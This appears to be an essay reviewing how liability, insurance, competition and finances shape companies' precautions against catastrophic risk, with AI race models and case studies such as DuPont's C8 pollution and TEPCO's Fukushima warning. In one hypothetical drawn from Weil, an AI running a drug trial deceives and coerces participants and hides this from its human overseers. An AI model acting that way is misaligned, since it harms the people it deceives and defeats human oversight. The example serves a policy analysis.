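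This is good evidence that companies adjust their precautions to what they stand to lose. The plants had the same engineers and knowledge of toxic waste before and after the ruling, so misjudgment is a poor explanation for the change. But the effect was modest. Most of the pollution control stayed in place, presumably because of other laws, reputation and habit. The executives were also not risking their own lives, as they would be with an existential hazard. The study shows that the incentive in Shavell's model operates in large companies, but not how strong it would be against the fear of death.

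### Making companies pay for near misses

If courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, they might still make companies pay for the risk beforehand. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a disaster, the court should also charge the company for the disaster it risked. The extra payment would be punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

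He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. Dillon and Tinsley found that a lucky escape can make people bolder, but a $2 billion bill would probably make them more cautious.

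The award has to be larger if near misses are rare. Suppose only one in ten such systems causes a near miss that leads to a court case. The developer then pays $200 million on average for a risk that costs the world $2 billion, so the court would have to multiply the award by ten. The award also grows with the size of the catastrophe. If human extinction is valued at $8 quadrillion, a 0.2% risk of it would require an award of $16 trillion, far more than the $1 trillion company could pay.

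Bankruptcy is still a powerful threat if it is likely enough. The company in the model saves $9 billion by stopping at its private optimum, but loses $1 trillion if a near miss brings a ruinous award. It should take the extra care if stopping there carries more than about a 0.9% chance of such an award. If the first failure is likely to be the fatal one, a ruinous award is less likely and the threat fails to deter the company. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly when warning shots are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

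Present law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them exceed compensation by a large multiple. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules, but he prefers legislation because companies need to know what they will owe before they act.

A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests using the estimate a reasonable person would have made with the information the company had or should have had. He points out that regulators need a similar estimate, whether or not they write it down, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers regulation, but it does not make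 the probability easier to estimate. An estimate of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million.

Companies might respond by preventing the embarrassing small failures without doing much about the large one. For example, a developer could train its system never to lie to patients but leave untouched whatever would make it dangerous if it had more power. In the forum discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees this is a problem. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely the risk of the small harm is linked to the risk of catastrophe, so that companies pay most for small harms whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

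Ramakrishnan (2026) raises a more worrying objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems, since their findings could be used against them. He calls this perverse because society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. Weil's "should have had" standard is a partial answer, because a company could not escape liability by refusing to look. But it is hard to prove what a company should have known if nobody has done the research. Liability could then make the company's judgment worse, even though it is meant to correct the company's incentives.

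Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) had earlier argued, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, should support regulation of AI rather than replace it. They note that victims may be unable to trace their injury to a particular AI system, and that cases can take years or even decades. Weil, who wrote his article as a reply to theirs, admits that courts could not hold anyone liable for some of the causes of a catastrophe. If one company publishes a model, and this helps its competitors catch up and pushes another company into a careless launch, nobody could plausibly sue the first company for the result.

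### What insurers can and cannot do

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and more of it as their systems become more dangerous. A company would be allowed to launch only if an insurer agreed to cover it or its investors put up enough capital instead. The decision to launch would no longer depend only on people who stand to gain from it, and the company would pay for the risk immediately.

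Companies will not voluntarily buy enough insurance, because part of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. If Shavell's person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, that part is seven-tenths. A legal requirement to insure solves this, but it works well only if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device. If it cannot tell how well the plant trains its operators, the insured company saves money by training them badly, and may take less care than it did when its own assets were at risk. A frontier AI developer's precautions seem closer to operator training than to a safety device, since many of them are judgments about ambiguous test results. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that compulsory insurance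 can also keep out small firms whose activities would have been worthwhile.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators must carry insurance up to a limit and are not liable for losses above it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies the nuclear case to AI and argues that compulsory insurance can direct money into risk modelling and safer design, which would help later regulators. Weil rejects a liability cap for AI because the public would bear any losses above it. He says that regulators knew how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to do this for an AI system of unlimited ability.

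Without a cap, insurers, like their customers, could owe more than they can pay. A claim for $8 quadrillion would exceed 60 years of the world's economic output. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can also raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that it harms the people it is meant to protect.

An insurer that sold cover against human extinction would never have to pay a claim, because nobody would be left to make one. It would therefore have no financial reason to inspect the customer's safeguards, and competition would push the premium towards zero. Insurance can make a company pay for extinction risk only indirectly, by covering awards of the kind Weil proposes for near misses.

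Other remedies on Shavell's list can work before any harm occurs. The threat of prison can deter a director who has no assets to lose, provided that endangering people is a crime even when nobody dies. Regulators can also require safeguards as a condition of launching. Ramakrishnan thinks AI urgently needs such rules, with government bodies or neutral experts checking the developers' work. But regulators have to know which safeguards to require. Even a company that has obeyed every rule does not pay for the risk that remains, so, as Shavell points out, it may take on projects whose dangers to other people outweigh their benefits.

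## Does competition lower precautions?

For a company without rivals, the main drawback of precautions is the expense. Under competition, a company also loses ground to its rivals when its engineers spend six months testing a product instead of improving it. If the first to finish takes most of the reward, even a company that would willingly spend billions on safety may refuse to delay.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the level of safety that competitors would maintain in such a race. The model was designed for AI, but it fits any dangerous technology that gives a large advantage to whoever builds it first.

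### The race model

Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

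In this model, the only disadvantage of taking precautions is that they set a team back in the race. A team with no rivals would choose full safety (s = 1), so all the risk in the model comes from competition.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can stay behind, which is worth s(1 − e) to it: the chance that the leader succeeds, multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is better if

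s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With any more safety it would lose the race, and with any less it would run an extra risk for nothing. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

When enmity is 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, giving it an expected payoff just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.4, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If both had chosen full safety, their expected payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. The race makes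 both worse off even though neither has misjudged anything.

If both teams became far more capable by the same amount, the gap between them would stay the same, and so would the risk. Lower enmity would reduce the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could become less hostile by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims. *The IAEA Solution*, which models rivalry between states, describes a bargain of this kind, in which the follower gives up one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

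### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens if teams know less about one another. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The table applies their formulas with a maximum of 2, so capability can make twice as much difference to the race as cutting safety.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
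|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in safety would win the race. The race is safest when teams have no idea how their progress compares, because they cannot tell whether such a cut would be enough.

Extra teams usually add risk because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind. They don't when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

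In this model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is enough to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to the outcome. A number, m, represents how decisive a lead is, and a team's odds of beating its rival are exp(m × lead) to 1. A lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65% chance when m is 6. Disaster generally becomes more likely as m rises, because each cut in safety then does more to improve a team's chance of winning.

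Luck also changes the result about information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, letting rivals know each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous if m is above 6, but safer if m is below 6. When a small lead is not worth much, openness mainly shows some teams that they are too far behind to bother racing.

They illustrate this with the "missile gap", which Pinker cites as a costly false alarm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Accurate information might have slowed this race, although building more missiles is not quite the same as building them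 carelessly.

### Can rivals agree to wait?

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace questioned whether AI development is an arms race. If a careless winner dies along with everyone else, it gains nothing by finishing first, and rivals who understand this may each prefer to hold back.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is as bad for the winner as for the loser, and that a team can gain the lead by accepting only slightly more risk. The incentives can change if a team can get ahead only by accepting a large risk.

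Suppose two equal developers can each either rush or wait until their technology is safe. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one rushes, it is certain to finish first. The chance of disaster is the same whether one or both rush, and enmity is 0.5. The table gives each developer's expected payoff, on the same scale as before.

| | Rushing carries a 10% risk | Rushing carries a 40% risk |
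|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.75 each | 0.75 each |
| One rushes | 0.90 for the one that rushes, 0.45 for the other | 0.60 for the one that rushes, 0.30 for the other |
| Both rush | 0.675 each | 0.45 each |

If the risk is 10%, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.675 instead of 0.75. If the risk is 40%, they face what game theorists call a stag hunt. A developer that expects its rival to wait should wait too, since waiting yields 0.75 and rushing yields 0.60. Stopping together is then stable, as Grace suggested. But a developer that expects its rival to rush should also rush, because the disaster is equally likely either way and rushing gives it a chance of winning.

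In general, waiting together is stable if the risk from rushing is more than half the enmity. So people who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma may simply disagree about how dangerous AI is. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders.

Rivals can also disagree about the danger, in which case the least worried developer determines how fast they all move. If the true risk is 40% but one developer believes it is 10%, that developer will rush, and the other will then have no reason to wait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even actors who try to behave responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

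Real developers can revise their choices over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 20% a year when it develops at full speed and shrink by 10% a year when its rival does. Suppose also that safety research can keep up with development at half speed.

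If both firms race, each firm's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than if both keep to half speed (half of 20% minus half of 10%). They therefore race if racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster below 5%. If the risk is above 10%, the leader would rather slow down even if its rival never did, because slowing down reduces its profit growth by only 10 percentage points (half of 20%). Between 5% and 10%, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. One way to sustain restraint is for each firm to keep to half speed as long as its rival does, and to race forever if the rival speeds up.

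Agreement between the firms does not help outsiders if the risk is low. At a risk of 4% a year, both firms are better off racing together, even if the disaster would kill everyone. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms count only their own lost profits, and say restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about other people's losses.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range because a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival can respond. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowing a rival's capability is dangerous when it reveals a chance to overtake, but the teams in its model choose their safety level only once. When firms can respond to each other over time, this knowledge is also useful for checking whether a rival is keeping a bargain.

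Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that, above a certain number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

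### How much of the danger comes from rivalry?

Even without a race, a company has reason to take too little precaution, because most of the people it endangers are outsiders. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much a race adds to this problem. He considers three AI developers during the period when AI takes over AI research. Each developer divides its computing power among research, safety and customers. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

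| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 15 months | 81% |

The figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. Gan also fitted the strength of rivalry in his model so that three developers would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to explain that pace, but not that it is that strong.

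How much each cause contributes depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the race for the prize lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. Keeping the race but making each developer count all the danger it creates for the three of them lowers the risk to 33%. Each cause makes the other worse, because a developer that ignores most of the danger it creates will take a much bigger gamble to win a prize. Averaged over the two orders, the race accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

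The common rule maximises the developers' combined payoff, so it still leaves out everyone else's losses. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves the risk high. When Gan raises the share of computing power that each developer must devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%, because the developers put all the rest into research.

Competition can slow a company down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay a launch so that a rival goes first and they can learn from its mistakes. This could make a company more careful about a product that might embarrass it, but not about one that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

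### Do people cut corners to keep up?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. Each unsafe choice increased the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

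The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

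These patterns need confirmation, because the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment gives some evidence about the urge to keep up with a rival but did not test whether people care less when others bear the harm.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28,001,355 vehicle-emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Most testing facilities also repair cars, and a loyal customer's repairs and servicing can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Customers want their cars to pass, even if an honest test would better protect the people who breathe the exhaust.

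Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. Facilities with many competitors were also more likely to lose a customer after failing that customer's car. New facilities were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency, and facilities with loyal customers were less likely to.

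Bennett and colleagues think cleaner cars in crowded areas are very unlikely to explain the pattern. The effect was larger for cars whose results are easiest to fake. A mechanic can fake an older test, which measures exhaust from the tailpipe, by temporarily adjusting the car or testing a different one. The computerised tests used on newer cars are harder to fake.

Competition also seems to have encouraged cheating by carmakers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research in which fiercer competition led to more cheating on emissions. The research measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose.

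The inspections resemble an existential hazard in an important way, because neither the company nor its customer bears much of the harm. But the harm is small, and garage staff don't risk their lives by passing a car that pollutes too much. Airlines and nuclear plants, some of which have faced more competition since deregulation, are closer to the existential case because an accident can ruin the operator too. Where the state fixes the price of an inspection, garages also can't attract customers by charging less, so leniency is one of the few ways left to compete.

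The study is probably most relevant to firms that check AI developers' safety for a fee. If a developer can choose its inspector, and the inspector hopes for repeat business, more inspectors could lead to easier tests. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar finding that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market.

### When customers reward safety

Competition usually makes companies better at whatever their customers notice and value, and customers often value safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that customers, liability law and regulation can give companies a reason to make AI safe. They thought developers would need to cooperate where these incentives were too weak to prevent a race.

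Drug companies compete fiercely but rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, insurers, and doctors and patients who strongly prefer medicines with a proven record. It finds that AI lacks similar safeguards, partly because customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is.

Business customers may be better judges of safety, since they lose money when an AI model makes mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells such customers access to its AI model. The developer can charge more if the AI model is safer, and it generally invests more in safety when its customers compete with one another. So competition among buyers can increase precaution if the buyers bear the harm.

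Protection from extinction is a public good, however, so customers have little reason to pay for it. A hospital will pay for an AI system that misdiagnoses fewer patients, but not much extra for one that is less likely to cause human extinction. A developer that delays a launch for extra testing may also lose customers to a less careful one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Competition may therefore improve AI systems in ways that customers can see while reducing precautions against extinction.

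### "Others would be worse"

Some AI company leaders warn that the technology could be catastrophic while investing billions of dollars in it. A common defence is that someone will build it anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to be in the lead than a careless one.

The race model gives this argument some support. With enmity at 0.5, the leader that is ahead by 0.2 runs a 60% risk of disaster. If it took more care, the follower would win with a safety level of about 0.2, and the risk would be 80%. So even a leader that cared only about preventing disaster would accept the 60% risk.

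But the follower is that careless only because it is trying to catch a leader. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, and before the others choose how safe to be, the most capable one announces that it is leaving. The remaining two are only 0.1 apart, so the risk rises from 60% to 80%, and the leader should have stayed. If the third developer's capability is 0.3 instead, the second is ahead by 0.5, which is enough for it to choose full safety. The risk then falls to zero, so the careful developer would create the danger by staying in the race.

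Staying in the race can do even more harm if the careful developer is in second place. With capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, the leader takes a 60% risk only to stay ahead of its closest rival. If that rival left, the leader would be 0.7 ahead and would have no reason to take any risk. The rival could also stay without pushing the leader to take risks if it would rather lose to a safe competitor than win by neglecting precautions. But the leader would have to believe this, and a company that keeps matching its competitors' launches gives them little reason to believe it.

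Any developer can also make this argument. Three developers can each sincerely believe that the other two are more dangerous, but at most one can be right. Those who are wrong will add to the race while believing they are justified. A developer that takes the argument seriously should be able to say what would change its mind, such as a level of risk at which it would rather let a rival win. It should also welcome a rule that slows everyone equally, since it claims to be racing only because the others are. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that several developers were asking for someone to slow the race in September 2026. Their requests are consistent with the argument but do not prove good intentions, because common limits can also be in a company's own interest, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News.

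The defence also assumes that rivals will not slow down if the careful developer does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think they should, if the developer can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by easing off if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and by speeding up if it is small. Under his main assumptions, they hardly react to a small slowdown and only partly follow a large one. One developer's restraint then achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers, but it still makes the race somewhat safer.

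## What does the record of hazardous industries show?

Companies have run dangerous technologies for two centuries, so there is plenty of evidence about how much care they take. The best-known evidence comes from disasters, but these cases are unrepresentative because people study them for having gone wrong.

Investigations of disasters can't show how common ignored warnings are, or how much they raise the risk, unless they are compared with plants that had no disaster. Suppose managers at 300 of 1,000 chemical plants have ignored a written warning. Over ten years, six of those 300 plants have a disaster, and so do four of the other 700. Managers ignored warnings at only 30% of the plants, but someone who investigates the ten disasters will find an ignored warning in six of them and might conclude that most companies ignore warnings. Ignoring a warning made a disaster 3.5 times as likely,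 though 98% of the plants where managers ignored one had no disaster.

### Profits, debt and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Most of them had no fatal accident in a typical year. Rose tested whether an airline's profits in one year predicted its accidents in the next, allowing for the length of its flights, its experience, its foreign routes and general improvements in aviation. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

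Good managers might both make money and prevent crashes, which could explain the link between profits and safety. To test this, Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, and the link became stronger. It was clearest among the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect of profits on accidents at the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. A capable organisation would probably resemble a large airline more than a small one.

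Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so they provide better statistics. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 American firms from 2002 to 2009. Their 43,721 observations each cover one factory, warehouse or other site for one year. When a firm's debt rose by about 22% of its assets (again one standard deviation), injuries at its sites were 5.6% higher the following year.

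Debt and injuries might have a common cause, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash firms had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 banks stopped lending freely, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
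- During the 2000s, changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

In each test, injuries fell at firms that gained cash, compared with similar firms that did not, and rose at firms that lost it. An increase of one standard deviation in cash flow was associated with a fall of roughly 8–12% in injuries. The firms in the 2008 comparison had different injury trends beforehand, and the oil test covers only 19 companies. But three unrelated flaws are unlikely to have all produced the same result.

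Cutting safety probably did not save these firms money in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that each injury costs a firm $99,000, including lost work, insurance and the higher wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. They think safety is easy to cut when cash is short because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure. Precautions against an unprecedented catastrophe take even longer to produce benefits, and those benefits are even harder to measure.

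On this evidence a rich organisation should be safer than a poor one, but success also makes precaution more expensive. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied how American metal mines responded to changes in world prices. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, because each hour spent on safety then cost more in lost output. When a price change gave a mine more cash without making its own output more valuable, injuries fell. This fall was generally smaller than the rise caused by more valuable output. An organisation that can do most economically valuable tasks would have plenty of cash, but each day of delay would cost it a great deal.

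### Narrowly meeting a target

Stock analysts forecast companies' profits, and missing a forecast by even a cent a share can make a company's share price fall sharply. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied companies that exactly met or narrowly beat these forecasts, since many of them will have strained to do so. They left out regulated industries. Their sample had more than 35,000 yearly observations of sites belonging to 868 firms, according to the UCLA Anderson Review article *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

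The trade publication OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met or just beat earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably, a difference of about 12%. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel link the extra injuries to employees working faster or longer and to cuts in discretionary spending, which probably include training and supervision. The link between injuries and just meeting or beating forecasts was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk.

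Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a similar pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, as BYU News reported in *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its target, an accident was 7% less likely. This complicates Rose's finding, because if lack of money is the main problem, an airline that is doing very badly should be dangerous. Madsen's result suggests that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when a small saving could decide whether an airline hits its target.

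Attention from investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially if their internal governance is weak, and that their managers are more likely to talk about safety on calls with investors.

These studies show that precaution changes with a company's finances, but not whether the usual amount is too little. Rose says her results do not settle whether airlines had been buying too much safety or too little. But passengers' interest in arriving alive does not depend on the airline's profits, so an airline that takes the right amount of care in a good year probably takes too little in a bad one. The changes are modest, though. A company under financial pressure might have a tenth more injuries.

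### Nuclear plants after deregulation

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had let the utilities set prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell at market prices, so people worried that they would spend too little on safety.

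*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, and finds that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a safety failure can shut a reactor for months, during which it earns nothing.

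Lei and Tsai (2019) disputed the size of the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of studies that, like Hausman's, counted unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a *Comment* the same year. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, there is no sign that competition made the plants more dangerous.

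Competition made New York's garages more lenient because strict ones lost customers. The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, loses money by being careless, but Hausman stresses that this depends on a regulator being willing to shut the plant down. She also warns that the owner of a plant near the end of its life might skip some repairs because there is less future profit to protect.

Her main caveat is that nobody can directly measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. She assumes that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower risk of a large one, which is plausible but not guaranteed. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from such accidents. Those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and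 strains, which have little to do with explosions. All the comparisons between firms have this limitation, because they measure harms that happen often enough to be counted.

Investigations of individual disasters can fill part of the gap. They reveal little about how often companies neglect a danger, but they are a better source on what people inside a company knew and why they failed to act, because investigators can demand documents and question witnesses.

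### DuPont and C8

For six decades DuPont released PFOA (also known as C8), a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Lawsuits later forced the company to hand over its internal records, and Shapira and Zingales have published some of them online, including pregnancy test results, drinking-water samples and a memo of a 1984 meeting.

By 1961 DuPont's researchers had found that C8 enlarged the livers of animals. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont then checked on babies born to women who worked with the chemical, and two of seven had defects of the eye or face. By 1984 it had found C8 in local tap water. Executives met that year to discuss how to reduce C8 emissions. According to a memo about the meeting, they considered none of the options economically attractive, although they expected the company's legal and medical staff to favour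 eliminating the emissions entirely. DuPont went on using C8 and did not tell the people who drank the water.

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) conclude that polluting was a rational decision for DuPont, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around a billion dollars. They use the company's internal documents to rule out ignorance, bad luck and bad governance as explanations.

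The long delay between the pollution and the payment was crucial, as a later version of their paper emphasises. In February 2017, 33 years after the meeting, DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 claims for illness. As a rough calculation, suppose the executives had foreseen a 50% chance of paying $1 billion in 2017, and wanted a 10% annual return on the company's money. At the time of the meeting, a certain payment of $1 billion in 2017 would have been equivalent to paying $43 million immediately, and a 50% chance of it to about $22 million. Any precaution that cost more than this would have been a bad deal for shareholders, even if it prevented hundreds of millions of dollars of harm.

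Lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation are supposed to prevent such decisions. Shapira and Zingales (2026) examine how all three can fail together, as they did here. DuPont controlled most of the information, so neighbours did not know they had a reason to sue, regulators did not know what to restrict, and customers did not know there was anything to object to. In 2005 the company agreed to pay $16.5 million, far less than it was earning from Teflon, to settle the US Environmental Protection Agency's claims that it had withheld evidence about C8.

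The conclusion that polluting was profitable for DuPont depends on how likely the company was to be caught, which nobody can observe. DuPont also partly controlled that likelihood, since it decided what to disclose.

### TEPCO and the tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami over the sea defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water flooded backup generators and electrical equipment, the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

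The main buildings stood ten metres above the sea, and the wave was about 14 metres high. At the time, TEPCO's official estimate of the largest tsunami the plant might face was 6.1 metres. But in 2002 a government panel on earthquakes had warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. It estimated a 20% chance within 30 years for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres.

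They presented the figure that June to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. According to the government's investigation committee, managers heard that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and take about four years to build. In July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question instead. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

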